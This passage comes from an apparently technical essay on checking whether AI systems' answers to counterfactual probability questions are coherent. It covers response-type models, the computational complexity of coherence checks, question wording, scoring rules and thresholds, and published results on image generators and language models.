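| Always recovers | 0.1208 | 0.1206 |
| Helped | 0.3542 | 0.3539 |
| Harmed | 0.2542 | 0.2428 |
| Never recovers | 0.2542 | 0.2539 |

If we plot the three probabilities as a point in space, the coherent sets of answers form a solid whose corners are the four response types. Moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point on it brings us closer to every corner, and so improves the score for every type. But any change to answers that are already coherent would make the score worse for at least one type.

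The improvement is tiny for three of the four types, so the argument shows only that better answers were available at no risk, not that the AI's answers were bad. The argument requires that the patient has a type, but nobody has to know which one.

### If the patient has no response type

Dawid's objection to fixed responses resembles Lewis's rejection of the principle that, under any supposition, an outcome either would have happened or would not have. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) builds this objection into causal models by letting an equation allow several values. One example is an untreated patient who is certain to die without treatment and may or may not recover with it. In Beckers's model, the patient might have recovered if treated, and might not have.

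These models satisfy composition, effectiveness and a version of reversibility, but not uniqueness. They also preserve the link between counterfactuals and facts that Barbero gives up, so if a coin was tossed and landed heads, it would have landed heads had it been tossed. Beckers argues that Barbero's defence of the opposite answer confuses this toss with a future one. Barbero suggests in turn that Beckers's counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's. A tester who accepts Beckers's view can still mark an AI wrong for contradicting the patient's chart.

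Without uniqueness, even a question about probabilities needs careful wording. An AI that takes "would have recovered" to mean "was certain to recover" could reasonably give probability 0 to both "would have recovered" and "would not have recovered". The linear program would then report a guaranteed profit of 0.5 per unit staked, which is a false alarm. The tester should instead ask how likely recovery would have been with the drug.

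The limits on the share of patients helped still hold when recovery is partly a matter of chance. Suppose each patient has some chance b of recovering with the drug and c without it, and nothing further determines whether they recover. Watson and Beckers treat the two outcomes as independent once all their causes are fixed, so the patient's chance of being helped is b(1 − c). This is at least b − c and at most the smaller of b and 1 − c, so its average over patients must still lie between 0.2 and 0.5 in our example. Watson and Beckers also prove that models with and without chance allow the same joint probabilities for the treatment and the two outcomes. The answer 0.15 is therefore impossible in either kind of model, and the tester need not assume that patients have fixed response types.

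The accuracy argument is harder to defend if the patient has no type. No row of the table above then describes them, so it is unclear what it means for the adjusted answers to be closer to the truth. The tester can still reject the AI's answers as a set, because no causal model of either kind would produce them.

Beckers's approach can also be stricter than the standard one. If there are no hidden differences between patients, they all have b = 0.7 and c = 0.5, and the share helped is exactly 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. An answer of 0.25 would then be coherent but wrong. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers notes that Dawid has suggested the same independence assumption. Someone who thinks "helped" has no meaning for an individual patient would say the AI should have declined the third question, which would leave two answers that cannot contradict each other.

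Beckers's two papers give different probabilities for opposite outcomes of the same treatment. Suppose an untreated patient stayed ill, but would have had a 0.7 chance of recovery with the drug. The papers differ on the probability that the patient would have recovered if treated and would also not have recovered if treated. In the 2024 paper, these are separate claims whose probabilities are multiplied, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the 2025 paper, as in standard models, the probability is 0. The papers agree on the chance of being helped, so a tester can avoid the disagreement by not asking about opposite outcomes of the same treatment.

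### More variables, and why testers check only some of the rules

The number of response types grows very fast with the number of causes. A yes/no variable with k yes/no causes has 2^(2^k) response types, because each type specifies an outcome for every one of the 2^k settings of those causes. The table counts the combined types for a whole model in which each yes/no variable may depend on all the earlier ones.

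| Variables | Combined response types |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | About 2 billion |
| 6 | About 9 billion billion |

The drug, blood pressure and recovery already need 128 types. Andrews points out that a computer can solve the linear program in polynomial time, but that time is polynomial in the number of events and types, and the problem is the large number of types.

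If n probabilities are coherent, however, some mix of at most n + 1 types produces them. Checking a given mix is quick, but finding one can be hard. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, show that deciding whether such a mix exists is NP-complete. Checking coherence is also NP-complete for ordinary probabilities with no causal content, and for the yes/no answers that Halpern studied. Asking about counterfactuals therefore adds little to the worst-case difficulty.

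Multiplying unknown probabilities does add difficulty, for example in stating that the severity of an illness is independent of the response to a drug. Mossé and colleagues show that checking such statements is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Comparing two unknown conditional probabilities is just as hard. A conditional probability with a stated value doesn't add this difficulty, because the condition is still linear. If an AI says that 25% of the patients who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, then one unknown is 0.25 times another.

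Counterfactuals do become harder to check than ordinary probabilities when statements use a shorthand for long sums. Without the shorthand, a sum over every combination of 20 yes/no variables has to be written out as about a million terms. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with the shorthand, checking whether statements fit together is complete for the class NP^PP for ordinary probabilities, PSPACE for interventions and NEXP for counterfactuals. Computer scientists believe that each of these classes is harder than the one before. If the statements may also multiply probabilities, all three become equally hard again. A tester with a list of separate numbers from an AI faces only the NP-complete version.

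The tester must also choose a causal order before listing the response types. Mossé and colleagues note that, under a single order, if there is any chance that X affects Y, there must be no chance that Y affects X. But an AI that doesn't know whether Ann follows Bob or Bob follows Ann could reasonably give some probability to both. The question should therefore state the order, or the tester should include the response types for both orders.

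Because full checks take so long, testers usually check small groups of answers. Dragonevskiy shows that if the size of the groups is capped, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of questions. A violation in a small group still proves an error, and its guaranteed profit is never more than that of the full set. But checking small groups can miss violations. In the drug example, any two of the answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.15 are coherent together, so a tester who checked only pairs would miss the violation.

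Larger groups of answers can have the same problem. In an example adapted from Rovai, an AI considers three drugs that a patient could take one at a time. It says that each drug would cure the patient with probability 0.5, that both drugs in any given pair would with probability 0.25, that all three would with probability 0.2, and that none would with probability 0.2. But the first seven answers imply that the probability that none would is 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.05. The eight answers are incoherent, but any seven of them are coherent, so a tester has to check all eight together to find the error.

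## Writing, asking and scoring the questions

Badly worded questions can lead to violations of the axioms even when every answer is right. The tester therefore has to settle on a case, derive questions from the axioms, check that the questions are related as intended, ask each one in a separate session, and then score the answers together.

### Fixing the case

The tester first writes a dated account of what happened and puts it at the start of every question. For the drug, the account could read: "A patient fell ill with high blood pressure on Monday 1 June and took the drug that day. On Friday 5 June their blood pressure was normal. On Friday 12 June they were well." Here X stands for taking the drug on 1 June, W for normal blood pressure on 5 June, and Y for being well on 12 June.

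If one question omits some of this text, its right answer changes. In the drug model, 45% of all patients would recover without the drug. The figure is 18% among patients who took the drug, and 25% among those who took it, had a fall in pressure and recovered. An AI that answers 25% to the full question and 45% to a version without the chart is right both times, but a tester who believed the two versions were equivalent would record a violation.

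A program that generates cases can also produce patients who could not exist if it picks each value separately. For example, it may describe a severely ill patient who took no drug and whose pressure fell anyway. The drug model rules this out, so no answer about that patient is right. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates random causal models, along with questions whose answers it can compute. By default, it takes the values in its questions from simulated cases, so that the combinations can occur. A tester who works from real records can do the same by taking all the values for a question from one patient's record.

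### Deriving the questions

Each supposition needs an outside event that changes one variable and nothing else. The table gives a sample set of questions for the drug case, with the answers that are correct if the drug model is true. "No drug" stands for "Suppose the pharmacy had run out of the drug on 1 June, and everything before that had been as it was."

| | Supposition | How likely is it that ... | Right answer |
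|---|---|---|---|
| A | No drug | pressure would have been normal on 5 June and the patient well on 12 June? | 0.25 |
| B | No drug | pressure would have been normal on 5 June and the patient not well on 12 June? | 0 |
| C | No drug, and something that affects only blood pressure had made it normal on 5 June | the patient would have been well on 12 June? | 1 |
| D | A nurse had made sure that the patient took the drug on 1 June | the patient would have been well on 12 June? | 1 |
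| E | Something that affects only blood pressure had kept it high on 5 June | pressure would have been normal on 5 June? | 0 |
| F | The same as in E | the patient would not have been well on 12 June? | 1 |
| G | The patient had caught an unrelated infection on 11 June and was not well on 12 June | pressure would have been high on 5 June? | 0 |

The axioms require:

```
Composition:                  A ≤ C ≤ 1 − B
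Composition, with the facts:  D = 1
Effectiveness:                E = 0
Reversibility:                F + G ≤ 1
```

The composition rule from the previous section gives the lower limit on C, and the same reasoning applied to patients who would not have been well (B) gives the upper limit. The last rule holds because the events in F and G cannot both be true of this patient. If they were, reversibility would imply that the patient was in fact unwell on 12 June, but the chart shows the patient was well.

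A tester can get more sets from composition by changing the order of the suppositions. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing interventions made one by one with the same interventions made together. Here, withholding the drug and then lowering the pressure should give the same answer as C.

Question E is too easy, because an AI can pass it by repeating the supposition. A harder test is to ask the AI to describe the whole fortnight. A person or a second model then has to find the pressure on 5 June in that description, and either can misread it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* describes effectiveness as typically the hardest of the axioms to measure without bias, because doing so ideally requires an oracle that can tell whether the change took effect.

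Small changes of wording can alter the event or the reading of "if":

- "Suppose the doctor had not prescribed the drug" invites backtracking to a mild illness, which makes recovery look much more likely than the empty pharmacy does.
- "Suppose the patient had still been ill on 12 June" has the same effect in question G. The AI may infer that the drug had failed and that the pressure had therefore stayed high. It could then give 1 to F and 0.8 to G, breaking the rule with two answers that are each reasonable on their own reading.
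- "Recovered by 12 June" is not the same as "well on 12 June". A patient who recovered on the 8th and relapsed on the 11th satisfies only the first.

The infection in question G prevents backtracking, but it also makes the question easy, because almost anyone can see that an infection on the 11th did not raise the pressure on the 5th. Testers have to accept some easiness, because if they leave the wording loose to keep a question hard, they can't tell whether the AI failed the axiom or read "if" differently.

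### Checking that the questions fit together

A person can check every set if there are only a few dozen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the work for thousands of sets in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their questions were about future events, but most of the method also applies to counterfactual questions.

The starting material was single yes/no questions, each with a title, detailed criteria for a yes answer, and a date. Some came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, some from news articles, and some from the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o then combined the questions to fit ten rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. It was told to keep every detail of the original questions, because the forecaster would see only the combined one. It was also told to avoid phrasings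 like "Will P happen or will Q happen?", which sounds like a request to choose between the two.

Random combinations of questions are often absurd. A forecaster has little reason to have considered whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, and its answer may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary questions. For each rule that needed more than one original question, Paleka and colleagues therefore took 2,000 possible combinations, had a model score each from 0 to 10 for how sensible it was to ask, and kept the best 200. Counterfactual questions have the same problem when the supposition has no bearing on the outcome, as in asking whether the patient would have recovered if the pharmacy had been painted green.

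Another model call then checked that each set had the intended logical structure. For the rule that Q must be at least as likely as P if P implies Q, the instructions include this pair:

- P: At least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050.
- Q: Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050.

The checker should reject this pair, because P implies Q only if the world's population stays above 6 billion, and the question doesn't say it will. The implication does hold at today's population of 8 billion, half of which is 4 billion. The checker should accept a pair in which P defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and Q lowers the figure to 10, with everything else the same.

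For counterfactual questions, the checker also has to check that the questions give the same evidence about the patient, date the variables in the same way, and change each variable by an outside event. A checking model may backtrack just as the tested model does and approve a set that it should reject, so it is worth having a person read a random sample of the approved sets and every set that produces a violation.

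The tester can also check the rules themselves by answering the questions from a model whose equations are known. The right answers in the table above satisfy all four rules. If they didn't, the test would be wrong. Panayiotou and colleagues checked their program this way on randomly generated causal models with 3, 5 and 10 variables. For each model, they drew sets of variables at random and tested composition, effectiveness and reversibility in 50,000 simulated units. They expected no failures, since the axioms hold exactly in every unit, and found none. By contrast, about 5% of their statistical tests on the same program's data failed, mostly by chance. This kind of check finds mistakes in the logic or the code, but not ambiguous English sentences.

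### Asking each question in its own session

If an AI answers A and then C in one conversation, it can use its answer to A to give a consistent answer to C. The set then passes, but a doctor who asked only C might have received a different number. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their questions about a stock into a single query, the incoherence in their main model's answers almost disappeared. For their main results, they asked each question in an independent session to imitate users who share no context.

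Separate sessions are the better default because they test whether the answers people actually get are consistent, which is the usual concern. Asking the questions together is also legitimate, but it tests whether the AI can make its answers consistent when it sees how the questions are related. The tester should also turn off any memory that carries over between sessions and keep the model version, settings and instructions the same.

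Round-trip tests are the most vulnerable to copying, because the correct final answer is the same as the first answer. *Better Think Thrice* has the model do the whole test in one output. It warns that a model trained to make the two answers agree may learn only to do that, and suggests separate runs in which each step receives only the answer from the step before. This prevents copying, but it can leave later steps without the facts of the original case. It is safer to give the model the full chart again and ask: "Suppose the pharmacy had run out of the drug on 1 June, but a neighbour had given the patient the same dose that day. Would they have been well on 12 June?"

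Separate sessions only work if each question makes sense alone. The instructions for generating questions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) strictly require that the counterfactual question be answerable without the original one.

*Better Think Thrice* also shows two ways to misjudge a set. Its program compares answers as text, so it can count numerically equal answers as different if their format differs. The tested model also writes its own changes, so it can fail by reversing a change incorrectly, as happened in some of the examples the paper examines. The model's mistake in those cases is in writing the question, so a tester who wants to judge only the answers has to write both changes in advance.

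### Separating random variation from inconsistency

Many AI systems generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Fluri and colleagues call a model self-inconsistent if its answers to a single repeated input are enough to break a rule. This is still an error, since 0.45 and 0.40 cannot both be the right answer to one question. But it has a different cause from a stable disagreement between answers to two related questions, and averaging repeated answers can reduce it.

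To tell them apart, the tester asks each question several times, in a new session each time. Suppose the AI gives 0.45 to A and 0.40 to C, which breaks composition by 0.05, and its answers to each question have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. If 20 answers to each question still average 0.45 and 0.40, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/20), or about 0.016. The gap is about three times that, which chance would rarely produce.

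The tester can score each round of answers separately and average the scores, or average the answers first and score the result. Scoring each round separately measures the inconsistency users encounter, including random variation. Averaging the answers first comes closer to measuring only the stable inconsistency, and it never gives a higher linear-program score. Andrews and Sarkar tried both methods with five rounds. Averaging the answers first lowered the score only a little. Their main model gave the same answer in all five rounds 95% of the time, so random variation explained little of its incoherence.

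A useful control for yes/no answers is to ask the same question twice and count how often the answers differ. If answers to related questions conflict no more often than answers to identical ones, the test has detected only random variation.

### Four ways to score a violation

The simplest score is the absolute gap. If an AI gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the gap is |p + q − 1|. For this pair, the linear program from the previous section gives half the gap.

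Both scores treat a gap of 0.1 the same wherever it occurs. Paleka and colleagues object that giving a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 is a much milder mistake than giving them 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but in the second the AI gives the negation a probability of 1% in one answer and implies 11% in the other.

Their arbitrage score replaces fixed prices with a logarithmic market maker, a dealer whose price moves as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r gains log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not, using natural logarithms. A negative gain is a loss. Suppose the trader moves the price of the statement from p to r, and that of its negation from q to 1 − r. The total gain is:

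```
If the statement is true:   log(r/p) + log(r/(1 − q))
If the statement is false:  log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/q)
```

Raising r increases the first line and reduces the second, so the trader can guarantee most by choosing the r that makes them equal. The guaranteed gain is then

```
V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )
```

For 0.5 and 0.6, the trader sets r to about 0.45 and gains about 0.01 whatever happens.

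Their other score, which they call frequentist, comes from hypothesis testing. It imagines a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. Even this forecaster's answers would stray from the true probabilities, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The score divides the gap by the spread we would expect, leaving out n:

```
v = |p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )
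```

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1.

| Statement, negation | Absolute gap | Linear program | Arbitrage score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 1, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Infinite | 31.6 |

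The arbitrage score is about a hundred times higher in the second row than in the first, although the gap is the same. This makes sense if the AI's answers are literal probabilities, because someone who is certain of a statement should be willing to bet on it at any odds, which is inconsistent with giving it a 1% chance of being false. But an answer of 1 may only mean "almost certainly", and a single pair of contradictory certainties then makes the average score infinite. A tester can limit answers to between 0.001 and 0.999, which lowers the score in the last row to about 5.5, but that pair still adds as much to the average as 540 pairs like 0.5 and 0.6. Testers should therefore report the average alongside the share of sets that fail, as Paleka and colleagues do.

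This matters more for counterfactual questions than for forecasts, because several of the right answers are exactly 0 or 1. For question D, where the chart shows that the patient was well, the arbitrage score is −log of the AI's answer. An answer of 0.97 scores 0.03, three times as much as the pair 0.5 and 0.6. How serious that error is depends on whether the AI was unsure about the patient or only cautious in its wording, and the score is the same in both cases.

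For a rule like A ≤ C, all four scores are zero if the answers satisfy it. Otherwise, each score measures how far apart the two answers are.

### Setting a threshold

In logic any gap is a violation, but most of the gaps a tester finds will come from rounding. If an AI reports whole percentages, rounding moves each answer by up to 0.005, so rounding alone can produce a linear-program score of up to 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which reduced this maximum to 0.00005.

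Paleka and colleagues count a set as failed if its arbitrage score is at least 0.01, roughly what an AI gets for giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. For the frequentist score, they choose 400 imaginary simulations, which makes the standard deviation factor 1/√400 = 0.05. They allow 2.58 standard deviations, which covers 99% of chance variation, so the threshold is 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. Giving the two parties probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 fails both tests, but giving them 1 and 0.01 fails only the arbitrage test.

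The composition example passes both tests. With 0.45 for A and 0.40 for C, the arbitrage score is about 0.003 and the frequentist score about 0.07. The answers can't both be right, but they pass because the thresholds are set to ignore errors of that size.

Neither figure comes from the tested model. The 400 simulations are a convention, and Paleka and colleagues leave estimating how much a particular forecaster's answers vary to later work. A tester who has repeated the questions already has that information. The tester can score pairs of answers to identical questions, find the score that only 1% of those pairs exceed, and use it as the threshold for pairs of related questions. For larger sets, the tester needs a separate control, made by simulating answers that obey the rule and adding the variation seen in the repeats.

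A threshold based on chance can show whether a gap is real, but to judge whether the gap matters, the tester has to consider the decision that depends on the answers. If a doctor would treat at a 25% chance of benefit but not at 20%, a stable gap of 0.05 can be serious. Whichever kind of threshold the tester uses, they should choose it before seeing the scores or report the failure rate at several thresholds, as Fluri and colleagues do.

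### Choosing the cases, and how many

A tester can sample cases at random or search for failures. If the cases are drawn at random from a defined population, such as last year's patients at one hospital, the share of violated sets estimates how often the AI is inconsistent about such patients. An adversarial search looks for the cases where the AI does worst. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which alters chess positions step by step and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies, and found several times as many failures as random sampling did. Such a search shows that failures exist and what they look like, but the share of failures in it doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

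A search has another weakness when the questions are in English. It favours questions that produce a large gap, and an ambiguous question produces one as easily as a faulty answer does. A person therefore has to check the results more carefully as the search gets better at finding large gaps.

When sets are sampled at random, the number needed depends on how rare a violation the tester wants to catch. If 1% of sets produce a violation, the chance that n random sets all pass is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so testing 299 sets gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

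| Share of sets violated | Random sets for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 299 random sets all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of violations is below 1%. Estimating how often a common failure occurs takes a similar number of sets. If 20% of 300 sets fail, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

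These figures assume that a violation always shows up and that there are no false alarms. If chance alone exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, 299 sets would produce about three false alarms, as many as the real violations the tester is looking for. To find rare violations, the tester has to use a stricter threshold or repeat the questions in every failed set to see whether the gap persists.

The sets also have to be independent. Thirty patients with ten sets each give 300 sets, but if an AI that misjudges a patient tends to fail all ten, the 300 sets provide little more information than 30 independent ones. Andrews and Sarkar account for this by grouping results from the same date when they calculate their margins of error. A tester can similarly group results by patient, or use a new patient for each set. Asking three questions about each of 299 patients, with five repeats of each question,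 takes 4,485 sessions.

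## What tests of counterfactual answers have found

Researchers first turned the three axioms into measurements for image generators. Those results are also useful for testing language models, because some of the generators have known faults and we can see which measurements detect them.

### Image generators

Monteiro and colleagues trained image generators on handwritten digits in random colours, then used them to change either the digit or the colour of a picture. They also scored two methods they knew to be bad. One returns the original picture whatever the request. The other ignores the original and draws a new picture with the requested digit and colour.

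| Method | Composition: distance moved when asked for no change | Effectiveness: requested digits that a classifier recognises | Round trip: distance from the original after changing the digit and changing it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| Adversarial network | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

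The variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from that code. The adversarial network learns to produce pictures that a second network, which detects fakes, classifies as real.

A tester who uses only one kind of measure can give a top score to a useless system. A system that returns the original unchanged gets perfect scores on composition and the round trip, and its failure shows up only on effectiveness. Composition and the round trip are needed in turn to detect a system that ignores the original, because it does well on effectiveness.

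The second method also gives the distances a scale, because two unrelated pictures that share a digit and a colour are roughly 19 apart. The autoencoder's 6.0 looks fairly low on that scale, but when Monteiro and colleagues asked it for no change ten times in a row, feeding each result back in, the distance rose to 17.4 and almost nothing of the original picture was left.

A test of effectiveness can also miss side effects if the tester checks only the requested change. In another version of the experiment, each digit had its own typical colour in the training pictures. The same autoencoder still produced the requested digit 97% of the time, but it now tended to change the colour as well. The average colour error after a change of digit rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the colour range. The request also fixed the colour at its old value, so this was a failure of effectiveness.

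On photographs of faces, better effectiveness came with worse composition. The generator described each face with 42 sets of hidden variables. When it kept all 42 from the original photograph, a request for no change altered the picture by a distance of 3.7, and a classifier scored the requested smiles 0.85 out of 1. When it kept only 8, the smile score rose to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9 as the faces looked less like the original people.

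These measures cover only part of the axioms. The composition test covers only the special case that ties counterfactuals to facts, in which attributes are set to the values they actually have. It does not set one attribute to the value it would have had if another were changed. None of these experiments tests the axiom of reversibility, which, as explained earlier, is different from the round trip.

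### Better scores on chest X-rays, and a warning

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) applied the same measures to chest X-rays, with sex, race, age and disease as the attributes. With an earlier generator, changing the disease in an image also disturbed the signs of race. A classifier's score for identifying race differed by 16 percentage points between altered and real images, compared with 0.6 points with the new generator. The new generator did slightly worse on age. For every kind of change, the classifier's error moved further from its value on real images, by at most an extra 0.4 years.

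The paper warns against treating these scores as evidence that the images are causally right, and another of its experiments shows why. Each case is a point on an ellipse whose two radii are hidden, and the model must predict where the point would have been at a different angle, which can be checked with simple geometry. When the angle was assigned at random, an earlier model's average error was 607%, compared with 0.76% for the best new model.

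Yet that earlier model was invertible, meaning it could recover its hidden values exactly from a point and an angle. If we change the angle and then change it back, an invertible model returns to the original point, apart from numerical error. It passes the composition test for the same reason. Because the model passes both tests by construction, these results don't show whether its answers are right.

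### Comparing the measures with the true error

Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *CEPAE*. They wanted to estimate how sales of a drug would have developed if its patent had not expired. Nobody can check such estimates, so they also generated artificial series with known right answers. Each series has 30 steps and its own shock, unrelated to the event that lowers some of the series by 0.7 at step 20. The table shows the results for three models that were given a series without the event and had to estimate how it would have looked with the event.

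| Model | True error | Composition | Round trip | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.144 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 100% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 99.7% |
| CEPAE, the paper's own model | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 99.9% |

Effectiveness did not help rank the models by error, since the model with the perfect score had more than twice the error of the best one. Composition and the round trip ranked the models correctly, but they barely separated the models in the bottom two rows, although one's error was a quarter lower than the other's. When the models had to remove the event instead of adding it, composition put those two in the wrong order by a small margin. Three models are too few to establish how closely the measures track error, and I do not expect the relationship to be the same for other kinds of system.

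The paper also reports results for its own model without the penalty that limits how much information the code can hold. On store-sales data with a simulated promotion, this version had an error of 0.256, compared with 0.056 for the full model. It can store the whole series in its code and ignore the event. Such a model should do very well on composition, for the same reason that returning the original picture does.

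Garriga and colleagues added their own test of whether a model uses what happened in the particular case. They raised or lowered a few steps of the recorded series and checked whether the counterfactual estimate moved by the same amount. On the artificial series, the variational autoencoder had perfect effectiveness, but its estimate moved by only 46% of the expected amount, compared with 95% for CEPAE. A tester could do something similar with a language model by adding to a patient's chart a fact that matters with or without the drug. The test assumes that an unrelated change carries over one for one, which isn't quite right for the store-sales data, because the promotion multiplies sales.

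### Language models that change a problem and change it back

Most tests of language models on counterfactual questions measure accuracy on problems with known answers. *Better Think Thrice* mentions two from 2025. On CounterBench, a set of formal counterfactual questions, models of the time scored close to chance. The program RE-IMAGINE rewrites existing problems, for instance by adding a condition to a word problem, and computes the new answers.

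*Better Think Thrice* itself uses a round trip, which needs no answer key. The prompt has three steps:

1. Answer a question.
2. Make up a change to the question and answer the changed version.
3. Make up a second change that restores the original question, and answer again.

The model passes if its first and last answers match. It is given a few worked examples that show the format. The paper tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on three sets of problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), CruxEval (predicting the input or output of short programs) and MATH (competition mathematics).

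Consistency and accuracy were only loosely related. On GSM8K, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. On CruxEval the reverse was generally true, and on MATH both rates were low. If a model is right on 90% of problems but consistent on only 70%, on at least 20% its first answer is right and its last answer is different. If it is consistent on 70% but right on only 50%, on at least 20% it gives the same wrong answer twice.

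The paper's explanation for GSM8K is that the models had memorised answers to familiar problems and could not reason about changed versions. I don't find this convincing as it stands, because the last question is supposed to be the original one, and a memorised answer should help there too. The paper's examples suggest a simpler cause, which is that the models reversed their changes wrongly, as mentioned earlier. In one example, a child has 62 toys, of which 48 are blocks, stuffed animals and rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The model Phi-4 correctly answered that there were 14 balls. It then raised the total to 70 and correctly answered 22. To restore the problem, it put the total back to 62 but also cut the stuffed animals from 8 to 6, so its final answer of 16 was correct for the question it had set itself.

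Passing is just as hard to interpret, because the model can see its first answer. In another example, Qwen3 8B calculated that someone needs four bottles of sunscreen, and its plan for the later steps stated that the last answer should be four again. Its first attempt at restoring the problem gave two bottles. After finding that this had not restored the original, it made a further adjustment and got four. The paper counts this as the model catching its own error, which may be right, but the result would look the same if the model had kept adjusting until the number matched.

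A model can also pass the test with a wrong intermediate answer if the second change fully restores the original problem. *Better Think Thrice* argues instead that the last answer depends on the intermediate one being correct. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, 25 of them of one type. Phi-4 changed the problem so that five more of another type were sold within the same total, and answered 20. It then cancelled the change and answered 25, which would have passed even if its intermediate answer had been 30.

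So the test covers one consequence of composition, but not effectiveness or reversibility. The problems also state every relevant fact, which makes them questions about interventions under the distinction that Vashishtha and colleagues draw.

### Working out an effect whole and in parts

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, check whether a model's answer about a whole chain of causes agrees with its answers about the links. One quantity they use is the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for an effect. In the drug example, this is the share of patients the drug helps.

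The drug model shows how such a check works. The drug acts on recovery only through blood pressure. Pressure falls only with the drug in 150 of 400 patients, a share of 0.375. Recovery depends on the fall in pressure for everyone without a complication, a share of 0.9. The two shares come from independent background conditions, so:

```
share helped = 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.3375, or 135 of 400
```

This agrees with the count of response types given earlier. The calculation uses composition, because it replaces the drug with the blood pressure that the drug would have produced. But the case must also meet three conditions. The drug must affect recovery only through blood pressure, the background conditions for the two links must be independent, and the drug must never prevent a fall in pressure. A tester can ensure that these conditions hold in a constructed problem. For a real patient, an AI's answers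 may break the product rule only because the AI does not assume that all three hold.

Maasch and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Internal consistency compares the model's answers with each other, and external validity compares them with the truth. An AI that gives 0.5 for each link and 0.25 for the whole chain is consistent, but all three answers are wrong. Exact yes/no answers can't be valid but inconsistent, but probabilities can be if "valid" allows a margin of error. Suppose the margin is 0.02, and the AI gives 0.36 and 0.885 for the links and 0.355 for the chain. Each answer is within the margin, but the links multiply to about 0.319, which is 0.036 below the answer for the chain.

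The study tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a mathematical word problem, with and without asking for step-by-step reasoning. The results ranged from wrong and inconsistent to right and consistent. Errors increased as the causal paths became more complex for every model except o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Much stronger models have come out since, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Scoring both correctness and consistency is still useful, but only when the tester has the right answers.

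### Probabilities that no causal model could produce

Rovai tested a language model on 300 random causal models, each with a yes/no treatment and a yes/no outcome, and found that 28% of its answers were impossible. For each causal model, the language model received everything that observation and experiment could reveal. It then had to give the probability that the treatment was necessary, meaning that a treated case with the outcome would not have had that outcome without the treatment.

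One of Rovai's single cases uses the same recovery rates as the earlier drug trial, 70% if treated and 50% if untreated, so the possible range is again 29% to 71%. Claude answered 40% all five times it was asked. That is within the range, but the data give no reason to prefer it to 30% or 60%. Rovai says 40% comes from assuming that the two outcomes are independent, but this seems to be a mistake, because that assumption gives 50%.

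Unlike most consistency tests, this design shows which answer is wrong, because the tester supplies the recovery rates. The impossible answers were also easy to avoid, since a simple baseline that always assumed independence never gave one. The baseline's average error was 0.18, compared with 0.23 for the language model.

I would still be careful with the 28%, because it comes from one language model, which Rovai calls a secondary probe, and depends on how wide the allowed ranges are. With recovery rates of 70% and 50%, a guess has a fair chance of falling within the allowed range. With rates of 90% and 10%, the probability of necessity must be at least 89%, so most guesses would fail. A useful comparison would be the failure rate of random guesses on the same 300 models.

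The experiment doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that prediction cannot represent uncertainty about counterfactuals, because a single number cannot express a range, whatever its source. To test whether a language model's answers reflect that the data allow more than one value, a tester should ask for the lowest and highest possible values and check both.

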